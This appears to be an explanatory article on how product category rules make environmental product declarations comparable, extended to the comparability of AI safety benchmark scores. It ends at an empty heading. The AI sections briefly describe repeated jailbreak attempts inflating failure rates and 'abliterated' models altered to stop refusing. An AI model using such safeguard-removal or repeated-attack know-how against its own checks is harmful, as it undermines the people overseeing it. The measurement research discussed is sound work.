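# Category-specific safety evaluation rules for AI systems, and what environmental product declarations show about them

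## How environmental product declarations and their category rules work

An environmental product declaration (EPD) is a document in which a manufacturer reports the environmental impacts of a product, such as a window or a tonne of cement. A verifier checks it before publication. The figures come from a life cycle assessment (LCA), which adds up a product's impacts from raw materials to disposal. Because an LCA leaves many choices open, the manufacturer has to follow product category rules (PCR), which specify how to do the assessment for one group of products. A programme operator, the body that runs an EPD scheme, issues the rules and publishes the declarations. The Swedish energy company Vattenfall published the first EPD in 1998, for hydroelectric power. EPDs are now most common in construction.

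Environmental product declarations and their category rules are meant to let a buyer compare two products that do the same job. Buyers of AI systems would like to compare safety in the same way. A hospital choosing between two chatbots for its patients may have a safety report from each developer, but no assurance that both developers measured the same thing in the same way. Whether category rules could help the hospital depends on what they do for products such as windows and cement.

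### What a life cycle assessment adds up

An assessor starts with an inventory. For each process in the product's life, from quarrying sand for the glass to landfilling the frame, the assessor records what goes in (materials, fuel, electricity) and what comes out (the product, waste, emissions). The next stage condenses this long list into a few totals. Each total belongs to an impact category, meaning an environmental problem such as climate change, acidification or depletion of the ozone layer. The assessor multiplies the mass of each substance by a factor for its strength and adds up the products:

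impact = m₁ × f₁ + m₂ × f₂ + …

Here m is the mass emitted and f is the characterisation factor. Carbon dioxide is the reference gas for climate change and has a factor of 1. Methane has a factor of roughly 30 over a century. A process that emits 10 kg of carbon dioxide and 0.1 kg of methane therefore scores about 13 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent.

These totals are potential impacts per unit of product. According to ISO's *Environmental statements and programmes for products* (2026), the final draft of the current international standard for EPDs, they do not predict actual damage or show whether anything has crossed a threshold or safety margin. The reader of an EPD has to judge whether the quantities are too large.

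Two assessors can study the same factory and reach different emissions figures for the same product without either making a mistake. Suppose a sawmill emits 100 kg of carbon dioxide while turning logs into 600 kg of planks and 400 kg of wood chips, which it sells to a board maker. Dividing the emissions by mass assigns 60 kg to the planks, while dividing them by revenue assigns 90 kg if planks bring in 90 per cent of the money. Practitioners call this step allocation, and there are reasonable arguments for both methods.

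There are many such choices. The assessor may or may not count the construction of the factory. If the factory buys certificates for wind power, the assessor can use the emissions of wind turbines or those of the national grid. Someone has to assume how many years the window will last and how much of its aluminium will be recycled. Measurements at the factory cannot settle these choices, and rule sets that settle them differently give different results for the same product.

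### From the panel to the published declaration

If no suitable rules exist for a product, the first step is to write them. A programme operator may be a company, a trade association, a public authority or a scientific body. Examples include EPD International, the Swedish company behind the International EPD System, and Smart EPD in the United States.

Operators are supposed to avoid duplicate rules. ISO's *Environmental labels and declarations* (2017), the technical specification for developing PCR, requires a panel to look for existing rules first and to justify any decision not to use them. If new rules are needed, EPD International's *PCR development* has the operator's secretariat appoint a moderator, who draws up a timetable and assembles a PCR committee of parties with balanced interests. The committee for construction products included a Swedish research institute and a concrete industry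 body. Smart EPD's *Product Category Rules Committee Guidelines* (2025) puts the upper end of committee size at 15 or 20 people.

The committee then drafts the rules. ISO requires them to be based on at least one assessment that covers the full life cycle of a product in the category, or on a comparable footprint study, so the members' judgment alone is not enough. In practice, somebody has already done the calculation at least once and knows which stages contribute most to the result.

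The draft then goes to open consultation, where anyone may comment. EPD International allows two months for comments, while Smart EPD typically posts a draft for thirty days. EPD International's *Construction Products* (2025), the main rules for products from sand to lifts, lists two contributors from the 2019 consultation and seventeen from late 2024. The committee has to respond to the comments and try to resolve those that conflict.

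A separate panel checks that the methods in the revised draft are scientifically and technically sound. At Smart EPD this panel has at least three members: a chair with LCA expertise, a product expert and another LCA expert. EPD International uses its standing technical committee and excuses members who have a conflict of interest. After approval, the operator gives the rules a registration number and publishes them. The 2025 version of the construction rules was published about six months after its consultation opened.

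The manufacturer's part begins when it picks the rules that apply to its product. If several sets apply, it may choose among them, although EPD International's *Getting started* recommends the set with the most specific scope. The manufacturer does the assessment itself or hires a consultant, then compiles the results in the operator's format. EPD International's *EPD development* prohibits ratings, judgements and direct comparisons with other products in the finished document, so readers must make any comparisons themselves.

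A verifier then checks the data, the model and any additional information against the category rules and the operator's general instructions. The verifier is often an approved individual or an accredited certification body. A company that produces EPDs in bulk can instead have its whole process certified, or use a calculation tool that a verifier has already approved. The ISO standard requires independent verification but lets the verifier come from inside the company, except for EPDs aimed at consumers. Once the verifier approves the EPD, the operator confirms that the paperwork is complete and puts the EPD in a public library.

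### The layers of rules

A window maker in Europe follows several layers of rules, each set out in its own document and narrower than the one beneath it.

| Scope | Document | What it governs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any life cycle assessment | ISO 14040 and ISO 14044 | The method: inventory, impact assessment, interpretation |
| Any EPD | ISO 14025 | How an operator runs a programme, makes category rules and organises verification |
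| One operator's programme | General Programme Instructions | Administration and the operator's basic rules |
| All construction products | EN 15804 (Europe), ISO 21930 (worldwide) | Core rules: life cycle stages, indicators, allocation |
| Construction products, one operator | EPD International's PCR 2019:14 | How to apply the core rules, with additions |
| Windows and doors | EN 17213 | Complementary rules for this product group |

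ISO 14025, the standard for EPDs in general, was revised in June 2026. EPD International's *ISO 14025:2026 is published!* (2026) reports that this is the most comprehensive revision since the standard first appeared in 2006. The new edition drops the name "Type III environmental declaration", still common in documents from before 2026, adds requirements for the software tools that now generate many EPDs, and puts more weight on impartiality.

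Core rules exist because category panels working separately would each invent their own method. A shared method matters a good deal in construction, where a designer wants to add the figure for a window to the figure for a wall. A complementary PCR, or c-PCR, supplies what the core rules leave open for one group of products. BSI's *Windows and doors*, the British edition of EN 17213, makes clear that it works together with EN 15804 and does not replace it. Operators can adopt such standards in full. EPD International's *Windows and Doors* (2026) is thirteen pages long, and its method section is a single line referring to PCR 2019:14 and EN 17213. EPD International held no consultation or review of its own, since the European standards body CEN had already done both.

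The layers of rules sometimes conflict. EN 15804 and ISO 21930 assign some processes, such as electricity generation, to different stages of the life cycle. EPD International works around this by requiring manufacturers to report the stages from raw material to factory gate as one sum, which is the same under both standards. A manufacturer that follows EPD International's construction rules must still meet a few extra requirements to claim that its EPD complies with ISO 21930.

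### What category rules fix

At the most basic level, category rules set the unit that every number in the declaration refers to. A declared unit is an amount of product, such as 1 m² of window. A functional unit is an amount of service, such as 1 m² of window that insulates to a stated level for 25 years. ISO reserves the declared unit for cases where nobody can state the product's function and full life-cycle scenario. Such cases are common. For example, a manufacturer of steel bars may not know where the bars will be used.

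An invented example shows how the choice between a declared unit and a functional unit can change which product scores better. Window A causes 100 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per square metre and lasts 25 years. Window B causes 150 kg and lasts 50 years. Per declared unit, A's emissions are a third lower. But if the functional unit is 1 m² of window for 50 years, the building needs two of A, so A scores 200 kg and B still scores 150 kg. EPD International scales results for lifespan in the same way. If the reference period is ten years, a product that lasts five years counts twice and one that lasts twenty counts half.

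Engineers describe a window's insulation by its U-value, the rate at which heat passes through each square metre for each degree of temperature difference between inside and outside. A lower value is better. Triple glazing takes more glass than double glazing, so it tends to look worse per square metre, although the third pane saves heat. EPD International's rules do not require window makers to report the energy a building uses because of the window, so the totals may leave out the heat saved. Stating the U-value in the functional unit at least keeps readers from treating the two windows as the same product.

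Under those rules a manufacturer may use a functional unit only where a complementary PCR allows it. Without a complementary PCR, the manufacturer must use the declared unit. The declaration from Rationel (2023), a Danish maker of windows and doors, sets requirements for a valid comparison, such as identical units.

The system boundary determines which processes are counted. Construction EPDs divide the life cycle into lettered modules. A1 to A3 run from raw materials to the factory gate, A4 and A5 cover transport to the site and installation, B covers use, and C covers demolition and disposal. Module D records effects beyond the life cycle, for example when recycled aluminium replaces new metal. Most construction EPDs must report A1 to A3, C and D. EPD International always excludes commuting, business travel and research. It also generally excludes the building of factories and machines,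 because the available data are too poor and would make the results less certain.

The rules require a manufacturer to use its own measurements for the processes it controls, but allow it to use databases for much of what happens upstream. It may leave out very small flows if it counts at least 99 per cent of the mass and energy entering each process. When one process makes several products, as in the sawmill, the assessor must first try to avoid allocation by splitting the process into parts and measuring each. If that fails, the shares of emissions allocated to planks and chips must add up to the whole, so that no emissions are missing from both declarations. The assessor may not subtract impacts that the by-product supposedly avoids elsewhere.

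The rules also list the impact categories that must be reported, so a manufacturer can't report only the favorable ones. EN 15804 requires thirteen indicators, and EPD International requires one more for climate.

Category rules at EPD International are valid for three to five years, with four as the default, and an EPD is normally valid for five. If changes in technology or other circumstances raise an EPD's climate result by 10 per cent or more during that time, its owner must update or withdraw it. New category rules do not cancel EPDs made under the old ones, so at any moment the library holds valid EPDs that follow different versions of the rules.

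### Who uses the declarations

Most readers of EPDs are businesses. To calculate the footprint of a planned building, an engineer multiplies the quantity of each material by the figure in the relevant EPD and adds up the results. Because the figures are split into modules, the engineer can keep the factory figures and replace the default transport distance with the real one. Green building certification schemes, such as LEED and BREEAM, also use EPDs.

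Public purchasers use environmental product declarations (EPDs) to set conditions on what they buy. The Buy Clean California Act of 2017 sets emissions limits for certain construction materials the state buys, including structural steel and flat glass, and suppliers use EPDs to show that they comply. This gives manufacturers a commercial reason to publish a declaration and to want it to report low emissions.

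### How developers evaluate AI safety today

Safety evaluation of AI systems has a simpler structure. The evaluator picks a behaviour to test, such as whether a chatbot will give instructions for making a weapon, and assembles a set of test inputs, called a prompt set. The system answers each prompt, often several times because its answers vary. A scorer then judges the safety of each answer. The scorer is usually a second language model, called a judge model, that grades answers against a rubric (written grading instructions), together with a threshold that separates a pass from a failure. The score is the share of answers that fail, or the share that pass.

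Suppose the prompt set has 400 requests and the judge grades each answer from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful). Twelve answers receive a 4 or 5, and another 28 receive a 3. A developer who counts grades of 4 and above as failures reports a failure rate of 3 per cent, while one who counts grades of 3 and above reports 10 per cent for the same answers. The choice of threshold changes the reported result, as the choice of allocation method did in the sawmill example.

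Developers publish the scores in their own safety reports, often called system cards or model cards, which they release alongside a new model. Government institutes and independent evaluators also test some models, and developers sometimes include those findings. Usually, though, the developer chooses the prompt set, scorer and threshold, runs the test, and writes the report. Some reports describe the prompts and rubric in detail, and others give little more than the percentage.

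## When two environmental declarations can be compared

Two results are comparable if a difference between them reflects the products and not the way the manufacturers calculated them. Suppose one window's declaration shows 100 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent per square metre and another's shows 80 kg. If both manufacturers counted the same processes and made the same assumptions, the second window probably causes lower emissions. If the second manufacturer left out disposal or assumed a longer life, a buyer can't tell whether the 20 kg difference comes from a better window or a different calculation.

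Two declarations can be comparable even if both are inaccurate. If both manufacturers leave out the same 10 kg per square metre, both figures are too low, but the difference between them is still correct, and a buyer needs that difference to choose. For the same reason, even an arbitrary category rule can help with a question that has no correct answer, such as how to divide a sawmill's emissions between planks and chips, as long as every manufacturer follows it.

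### What has to match

The 2006 edition of ISO 14025 set out conditions for treating two declarations as comparable, which *Environmental Product Declarations (EPD)* (Foster and Anderson, 2024) summarizes in eight points. The two declarations must have identical product categories, functional units and cut-off rules, which set how small a flow must be for an assessor to ignore it. They must also report the same environmental indicators, calculated in the same way. Other features need only be equivalent, including the system boundary, the data quality requirements, the methods for collecting data and allocating emissions, and the period of validity.

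Declarations built from modules, such as construction declarations, must meet a further condition to be compared. If a declaration omits a life cycle stage, the impacts of that stage must be insignificant, or the data for it must be the same for both products.

Foster and Anderson call the list stringent. Construction standards and operators' rules settle some of its requirements, such as category definitions, cut-off rules and validity periods, but the reader has to check the rest. Foster and Anderson add that the list covers the data quality the rules require, but the quality each manufacturer achieves also matters a great deal.

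EN 15804, the European core standard, is less strict about function and allows products that perform differently to be compared if both do what the client and the law require. Foster and Anderson give the example of concrete blocks that differ in how well they block sound and heat. The blocks are comparable if the wall only has to carry a load, because those differences are then irrelevant. For an outside wall, the comparison has to include the extra insulation that the poorer block needs.

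Readers still have to convert the results to a common unit, because block makers declare them per cubic metre, per square metre or per kilogram. In an invented comparison of two load-bearing walls, 1 m² of each wall weighs 200 kg, and the lorry emits 0.1 kg of carbon dioxide for each tonne it carries one kilometre.

| | Block A | Block B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declared result | 200 kg per m³ | 90 kg per tonne |
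| Amount in 1 m² of wall | 0.1 m³ | 0.2 tonnes |
| Emissions from the blocks | 20 kg | 18 kg |
| Emissions from the mortar | 1 kg | 2 kg |
| Transport to the site | 1 kg (50 km) | 4 kg (200 km) |
| Total | 22 kg | 24 kg |

Block B has lower emissions at the factory gate but higher emissions in the wall. An engineer who compared only the factory figures would have picked the wrong block, even though both declarations were correct. The comparison can leave out disposal because both blocks end up as the same rubble. If one of them contained wood chip, the engineer would have to include disposal, since the carbon stored in the wood is released at the end of the block's life.

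Some declarations cannot be compared even after careful unit conversion. *EPD Requirements in Procurement Policies* (Lewis, Huang and colleagues, 2021) advises against using declarations to choose between different materials, such as concrete and wood. A designer making that choice needs an assessment of the whole building. The paper also excludes industry-wide declarations, which average results from many manufacturers and so cannot distinguish one product from another.

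### One window, ten results

Researchers at Aalborg University in Denmark tested whether category rules make declarations comparable by assessing the same product under different rules. They modelled a hypothetical window from a hypothetical Danish manufacturer, measuring 1.23 m by 1.48 m, with triple glazing, a wooden frame and aluminium cladding. The functional unit was 1 m² of window with a U-value of 0.5 and a life of 25 years, about as long as Danes typically keep their windows.

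The team chose the four operators that publish most of the declarations relevant to Danish building: EPD Denmark, EPD Norway, EPD International and Germany's Institut Bauen und Umwelt (IBU). All four fall under ECO Platform, an association that promotes mutual recognition between operators. The team compared the operators' general instructions, construction rules and window rules, and turned the differences that affect the numbers into ten scenarios. By the team's reading, a manufacturer could publish any of the ten as a compliant declaration. The scenarios consist of five sets of assumptions, each run once with ordinary electricity and once with certificates for wind power.

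These are the five runs with ordinary electricity:

| Rules | Service life | End of life | Transport to site | Washes per year | Climate result against the base case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EPD Denmark, EN 15804 only | 25 years | Incineration | 280 km | 4 | Base case |
| EPD Denmark, with European window rules | 30 years | Recycling | 400 km | 4 | 17% lower |
| IBU | 50 years | Incineration | 280 km | 4 | 43% lower |
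| EPD Norway | 25 years | Incineration | 300 km | 3 | Within 10% |
| EPD International | 25 years | Incineration | 280 km | 4 | Within 10% |

The team treated a difference of more than 10 per cent as significant, the same threshold at which a manufacturer must update its declaration.

Most of the 43 per cent comes from scaling the result for lifespan. With an assumed life of 50 years, the declaration counts only 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5 m² of window. This halves the emissions from making, delivering and disposing of the window, but not those from washing, because the glass needs cleaning for 25 years in either case. The total therefore fell by 43 per cent rather than 50. Washing must have made up about 14 per cent of the base total, since halving the other 86 per cent gives a reduction of 43 per cent.

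The 50 years is IBU's default for manufacturers that cannot determine the service life of their own windows. The European window standard, EN 17213, allows up to 30 years where documentation is missing. A manufacturer with records showing that its windows last 25 years can't use these defaults, but a competitor with no records can, which makes its identical window look much better.

With a 30-year service life, the declaration has to account for 0.83 m² of window, or 17 per cent less, and the climate result was also 17 per cent lower. The researchers attribute this drop to service life, but that can't quite be the whole explanation, because the total should fall by only about 14 per cent if washing stays the same. The scenario also assumed recycling instead of incineration and a longer drive to the site.

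The recycling assumptions affect module D more clearly, which is separate from the total. The credit for recovered materials was 6 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent in the base case and 34 kg in the scenario with recycling. The team could not find data from the Danish waste industry to support the default assumptions behind the larger credit.

The second and fifth rows of the table are both based on the European standard EN 17213, which EPD International had adopted for windows. One row uses a 30-year life, recycling and 400 km of transport, and the other uses 25 years, incineration and 280 km. Part of the spread therefore arises within a single set of rules, from values that the rules suggest but do not require.

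The Norwegian result was within 10 per cent of the base case, but only because two large differences offset each other. Emissions from manufacturing were 12 per cent lower and emissions from washing were 83 per cent higher. If washing was about 14 per cent of the base total, the increase added some 12 points, and the fall in manufacturing removed at most 10. A designer who looked only at the totals would conclude that the Norwegian rules and the base case give similar results. Building assessments often take the manufacturing figure from one declaration and the maintenance figure from another, which here would mix two methods that give different results for both stages.

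Wind power certificates lowered the result under every set of rules and left the general pattern unchanged, except under EPD International, where the researchers had also switched to a different kind of assessment. Ordinary declarations use attributional assessment, which divides the emissions of existing production among the products. Consequential assessment estimates how emissions would change if people bought more of the product. The researchers interpreted an obscure passage in version 4.0 of EPD International's instructions as permitting consequential assessment, and the switch changed the result. This is the weakest of their ten scenarios because it depends on that interpretation. EPD International now uses version 5.0.1.

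All thirteen mandatory indicators, not just climate, differed from the base case by more than 10 per cent under the IBU rules, and ten did under the Danish scenario with European window rules.

The experiment's designers acknowledge its limits. It covered one fictional window in one country, and nobody outside the team verified the calculations. A verifier might have rejected some of them. The experiment also shows how far results can diverge, not how far they usually do, because real manufacturers may not know about the disagreements or may not exploit them. But the possibility is enough to cause trouble for a buyer, since two windows could be identical even if the one declared under IBU's rules scores 40 per cent lower than the one declared under EPD Denmark's.

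### How many declarations pass

Gelowitz and McArthur (2017), in *Comparison of type III environmental product declarations for construction products*, checked how often the conditions hold in practice, using 50 published declarations for insulation, flooring and cladding and the 13 sets of category rules behind them. Within a product category, between 1 and 24 per cent of declarations were comparable. Among declarations that followed the same category rules, between 8 and 83 per cent were.

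The upper ends of these ranges suggest that shared rules help a good deal. But the lower end of the second range, 8 per cent, means that declarations can follow the same document and still almost never be comparable. Some failures were unrelated to the rules. Of the 50 declarations, 38 per cent lacked information that ISO required and 8 per cent contained internal contradictions, although all had passed verification.

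The definition of "comparable" also affects the count. An earlier thesis, *Evaluating the comparability of environmental product declarations* (Gelowitz, 2016), describes a partly automated tool for comparing declarations and category rules in the same three product groups. Some pairs that were comparable by international standards failed the tool's test. Flooring did better than the other groups, and Gelowitz links this to the flooring industry's longer experience of publishing environmental claims, which began with concerns about human health.

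A far lower figure circulates in Italy, where declarations have been compulsory in public building contracts since February 2026. CSQA's *2026 Building EPD* (2026), which the Italian certification body reprinted from a trade website, cites a 2022 article in the *Journal of Cleaner Production*. According to this summary, only 0.04 per cent of construction declarations were fully comparable with others in their group, and 89.15 per cent of the possible comparisons were invalid. The 0.04 per cent can't be a share of declarations, because the article looked at hundreds of them, and one in 500 would already be 0.2 per cent. It presumably refers to pairs, of which 500 declarations make about 125,000. About a tenth of the pairs would then be neither fully comparable nor invalid.

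Comparability is partly a matter of degree. Foster and Anderson treat each value in a declaration as one point in a range, and the more two declarations differ in method, the larger the gap between their values must be to indicate a real difference between the products. In the window experiment, changing only the method changed the climate result by up to 43 per cent with ordinary electricity. So if the results for two windows from different programmes differ by 15 per cent, their declarations cannot show which has the lower climate impact. If one result is a tenth of the other, the difference in rules is unlikely to be the only reason.

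CSQA also describes a tender in which a designer ignored this. The designer compared two concrete floors, one declared at 78 kg per square metre and the other at 142 kg, and specified the first. A losing bidder challenged the award, and the two declarations turned out to follow different category rules and assume different electricity and disposal. The authorities suspended construction.

### Where the differences come from

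The most basic cause of inconsistent declarations is that several organisations write rules for the same product. Europe had at least 18 programme operators in 2022, and a manufacturer could publish in Germany through three of them. Researchers have blamed this overlap since at least 2012. The Aalborg team found that rules for windows differed even on the unit. The European standards body and EPD International both used 1 m² of window without mentioning its function, while another rule set asked for one whole window of a standard size with its technical properties. EPD Norway was the only operator to specify a functional unit. A manufacturer that knows the differences can choose the operator whose rules make its product look better.

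Even within one rule set, an assessor may have a choice of methods. For timber, European rules let a sawmill choose among allocation methods, and the choice shifts the results by 2 to 33 per cent, depending on the environmental indicator.

The databases that supply upstream figures cause differences too. The two main ones, ecoinvent and GaBi, use different data and modelling decisions, and switching between them has changed individual indicators by as much as 20 per cent. IBU allowed both, along with a German public database, and conceded in its rules that this limits comparability. Foster and Anderson think results from the two databases are unlikely to be comparable without expert help, and they warn that a new version of the same database can also change a result. The problem goes beyond concrete and windows. *Environmental Product Declaration (EPD) Profiles of Ceramic Tiles, Sanitary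 Ware* (2026), by researchers at a materials institute in Belgrade, examines tiles, bricks, roof tiles and bathroom ceramics, and also finds that background databases, data structures and reporting formats influence how readers interpret the results.

Buyers are likely to overlook differences caused by green electricity certificates. If one factory buys them and its competitor next door does not, the competitor's declaration shows higher emissions for an identical process. Operators have also disagreed about which electricity mix a factory without certificates should use. At the time of the window experiment, EPD Norway and IBU used the national grid mix, while EPD Denmark and EPD International used the residual mix, which is the grid mix minus the electricity already claimed through certificates. By 2024, according to Foster and Anderson, most programmes in ECO Platform allowed certificates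 and required the residual mix for factories without them, but a few did not accept certificates.

Optional life cycle stages undermine the condition about omissions. *Methodological Challenges in Aligning EPDs with Whole Life Carbon Limits for Buildings* (Brisson Stapel, Balouktsi and colleagues, 2024) screened 7,529 valid declarations that followed the current version of EN 15804. The standard makes the stages for everyday use and maintenance optional. About two thirds of the flooring declarations included maintenance, and only about a third of those for precast concrete included the carbon dioxide that concrete absorbs from the air as it ages.

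Window declarations were less consistent. If a glass unit or a seal wears out before the frame, its replacement belongs under maintenance, but Brisson Stapel and colleagues also found it listed under repair and under replacement of the whole product. If washing really was about 14 per cent of the base total in the Aalborg model, a window declaration that omits maintenance fails ISO's condition for comparison with one that includes it, because that share is too large to be insignificant.

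Finally, the standards themselves change while older declarations remain valid. The previous version of EN 15804 expressed acidification in kilograms of sulphur dioxide and the current one expresses it in hydrogen ions, so the two figures can't be compared directly. North American declarations use another set of calculation factors. Climate results all use kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent, but the EN 15804 update raised them by roughly 3 to 5 per cent for the same product, mainly through higher factors for methane and carbon monoxide. Foster and Anderson expect that a later revision has reduced this difference.

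### Whether harmonised rules do better

A shared core standard is meant to remove many of these causes, and there is evidence that it removes some. In the insulation, flooring and cladding review, category rules written under the previous version of EN 15804 performed noticeably better than rules with no common core. All ten Aalborg scenarios followed the current EN 15804, and the rules still diverged on service life, disposal and transport, but the core standard leaves these matters to the narrower rules and to the assessor.

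Soust-Verdaguer and Palumbo (2025), in *How Consistent are the Environmental Data in Environmental Product Declarations*, analysed 106 declarations for precast concrete products from operators across Europe. They cite the window experiment as showing that modelling decisions can change a result, and ask whether concrete has the same problem. The most consistent declarations were for two kinds of floor component, thin precast slabs and lattice joists. These declarations all came from one operator, the French programme INIES, and shared a unit, a system boundary and a set of scenarios. For other products, the assumed distance from factory to site ranged from 30 to 2,570 km. Soust-Verdaguer and Palumbo conclude that operators could improve consistency considerably by aligning their category rules.

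The products under one operator also came from one national market, which weakens the finding because the similar assumptions may partly reflect similar factories and roads. Separating the effect of the operator from the effect of the country would require a product that several operators cover within one country, or a fixed product like the Danish window.

Soust-Verdaguer and Palumbo also found that the manufacturing emissions of concrete blocks without insulation ranged from 3.79 to 91.4 kg per square metre, a factor of 24. They attribute much of the spread in such figures to thickness. Declarations per tonne varied less than those per square metre, and they suggest that weight may be a fairer basis for comparison, but this seems doubtful. A thick block and a thin one made of the same concrete have the same emissions per tonne, but the thick one uses more concrete to build the same area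 of wall. A buyer comparing them by weight would miss that difference. A smaller spread indicates better comparability only if the differences that disappear were due to method.

ZVEI (2025), the German electrical industry association, still calls comparability a significant challenge and blames differences in methods, data sources and verification. Eurovent, which represents makers of heating, cooling and ventilation equipment, adds that the variety of operators, standards and databases raises manufacturers' costs and makes it harder to enter markets. Both represent companies that pay for declarations, so they have a reason to want a single system, but they name the same causes as the academic studies. At a conference in June 2026, Weniger and Traverso (2026) were still asking, in *Environmental product declarations and sustainability benchmarking in construction*, whether the available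 databases are consistent enough to compare the environmental performance of materials.

The revision of ISO 14025 that month was a cautious response. ISO now refers programme operators to specifications for writing category rules and for recognising each other's declarations, and it has added an annex with practical guidance on harmonisation. It encourages but does not require operators to harmonise. The standard names both flexibility and comparability as principles. It states that a declaration is not a comparative assertion, which ISO defines as a claim that one product is better than or equal to a competitor with the same function. Anyone who bases such a claim on two declarations must first establish that the declarations are comparable.

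The Aalborg researchers go further and recommend one set of rules per product group, the same default values everywhere, a single background database and one operator for a large region such as Europe. The experiment most directly supports their advice on defaults, because a common service life for undocumented windows would have removed most of the 43 per cent without merging any organisations. They concede that a single database might affect competition, and that operators might respond by each choosing a different one.

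A common database can also hide real differences. Lewis and colleagues describe a concrete supplier that stops buying from one of the most polluting cement plants in the United States and switches to one of the cleanest. Cement causes most of the emissions from concrete, so the new concrete has much lower emissions. But the category rules for concrete at the time allowed the supplier to use industry-average data for cement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cubic metre of concrete contains 300 kg of cement, and that the old plant emits 1.0 kg of carbon dioxide per kilogram of cement and the new one 0.7 kg. The true emissions from cement fall from 300 kg to 210 kg. If the industry average is 0.9 kg, a declaration that uses it shows 270 kg both before and after the switch.

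Both declarations would follow the same rules and use the same data, so the buyer would see no change. Lewis and colleagues therefore want suppliers to use measurements from the actual plant for processes with large impacts, and standard default data for other upstream processes. This requires the panel to know in advance which processes differ enough between suppliers to be worth measuring.

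## How far AI safety scores can be compared today

In the Danish window experiment, researchers applied different rules to the same product. This kind of experiment is easier to run on AI systems, because an evaluator can save a system's answers and rescore them under other rules. Several teams did this in 2026, and some results changed by much more than the 43 per cent difference between the window's declarations.

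*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) reviewed 373 studies and found no protocol that covers several aspects of safety and is applied consistently across the leading models. Developers differ, for example, in how many attempts they give a simulated attacker, which alone can decide the result. Suppose a trick for getting around a chatbot's safeguards works 5 per cent of the time. An evaluator who tries it once on each prompt would report a failure rate of about 5 per cent. An evaluator who tries it 50 times on each, and counts a failure if any attempt works, would report about 92 per cent, since 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92.

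### Five benchmarks, one set of answers

A benchmark is a published prompt set that usually comes with its own scorer. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) compared five benchmarks that test for harmful answers. All five take their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers, which list what customers may not do with a system. This shared source gave them a better chance of agreeing than most benchmarks have.

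The researchers tested 13 open models, which anyone can download. Four were general-purpose models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Three were "abliterated" versions, modified to remove the tendency to refuse requests. The other six were fine-tunes, models trained further, in some cases for a field such as finance or medicine.

Each model answered each prompt once. The researchers ran all five scorers on every answer, which gave 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer. Since the scorers graded the same answers, any difference between their scores on one prompt set comes from the scoring.

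The table shows what each benchmark's scorer checks for and its average result on answers to that benchmark's own prompts. Results run from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), except for HEx-PHI.

| Benchmark | Judge model | What the scorer looks for | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| JailbreakBench | Llama 3 70B | Specific harmful details | 0.20 |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o mini | Compliance, specificity and convincingness | 0.21 |
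| HarmEval | GPT-4o mini | Any ethical concern | 0.57 |
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2 6B | Some level of answer to the question | 0.97 |
| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o mini | Degree of compliance with a request that violates policy | 2.5 on a scale of 1 to 5 |

The crossed design shows that the high average unsafe rate for ForbiddenQuestions comes from its scorer rather than from unusually effective prompts. When the other scorers graded the same answers, the unsafe rate fell from 0.97 to about 0.12 with JailbreakBench's scorer, 0.29 with HEx-PHI's, 0.35 with HarmEval's and 0.45 with StrongREJECT's. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also gave rates close to 1 on the other benchmarks' prompts. It marks almost any reply that resembles an answer as unsafe, so its scores barely distinguish one model from another, and the researchers left it out of their rankings.

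Khan and Hadfield-Menell also compared how much the scorer and the prompt set affect a model's unsafe rate. For each model, they calculated the standard deviation of the unsafe rates (how far results typically lie from their average), first across scorers with the prompts fixed, then across prompt sets with the scorer fixed. The median was 0.155 across scorers and 0.099 across prompt sets. A model with an average unsafe rate of 0.30 would therefore often land anywhere from about 0.15 to 0.45, depending on the scorer. They call the comparison suggestive because the sample is small. Changing the scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models, and the statistical test was borderline (p = 0.05).

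JailbreakBench's scorer gave steadier results across prompt sets than HarmEval's or StrongREJECT's, with a standard deviation of 0.056 compared with about 0.14 for the other two. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute this to JailbreakBench's strict threshold, which requires specific harmful details. That is plausible, but a strict scorer also gives low rates on every prompt set, and low rates have less room to vary.

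Agreement between scorers also depended on the prompts. Scorers agreed most on answers to the StrongREJECT and JailbreakBench prompts, whose makers had selected requests with specific answers. They agreed least on answers to the HarmEval prompts, whose makers had used a filter that favours toxic language. Borderline cases divided the scorers most. For instance, a user asks how surveillance cameras can reveal private information, and the model explains the principle without giving instructions. Some scorers penalise the explanation, while others count an answer as unsafe only if it gives step-by-step detail.

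The study has several limits besides the size of the models. It used one answer per prompt, so it can't show how much the rates would change if the models answered again. Every scorer relied on an automated judge and no human graded the answers, so the study does not show which of the five scorers was most accurate. It also swapped each scorer as a whole, including the judge model, rubric, scale and threshold, so the results do not show which part caused the differences.

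### Wording and judge models

Other researchers have changed one part of the scorer at a time. Zhang (2026, *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*) changed only the judge's instructions. Six models answered the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, another public benchmark. One judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, then graded the answers under 12 versions of the instructions that all used the same definition of harm.

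For one of the models, DeepSeek V3, the share of answers judged harmful ranged from 13.3 to 37.5 per cent across versions of the judge's instructions. Some versions differed in structure, such as whether the judge had to assess each claim in an answer separately, but most of the variation came from rephrasing. One of the harsher versions called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", and a milder one called it a "senior AI safety evaluator". The share judged harmful varied by up to 39.6 percentage points for requests about copyrighted text, but was zero for harassment under every version.

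Changing the judge model seems to matter less if the criteria stay the same. *EmbodiSafety* (2026) tests how well models understand and respond to risks in embodied AI, such as robots. It regraded the answers of five models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, with two other judge models, using the same reference answers and criteria. No score moved by more than 1.5 points. One judge changed the order of three models, but their original scores were within 1.9 points of one another. In *UniSAFE* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both text and images, all three judges ranked the models in the same order as human graders did.

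One experiment in Zhang's study appears to contradict this. With GLM-5 as the judge, the average rate of harmful answers was 14.2 per cent, against 7.9 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4.6. But GLM-5 received only the third wording of each type of instruction, and the third wordings were also the harshest when Sonnet was the judge. The gap could come from the model, the wording or both. The better-controlled comparisons suggest that a detailed rubric with reference answers improves comparability more than a shared judge model does. But this evidence comes from only two benchmarks, and neither tests the kind of harmful requests that Zhang used.

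### Which rankings hold

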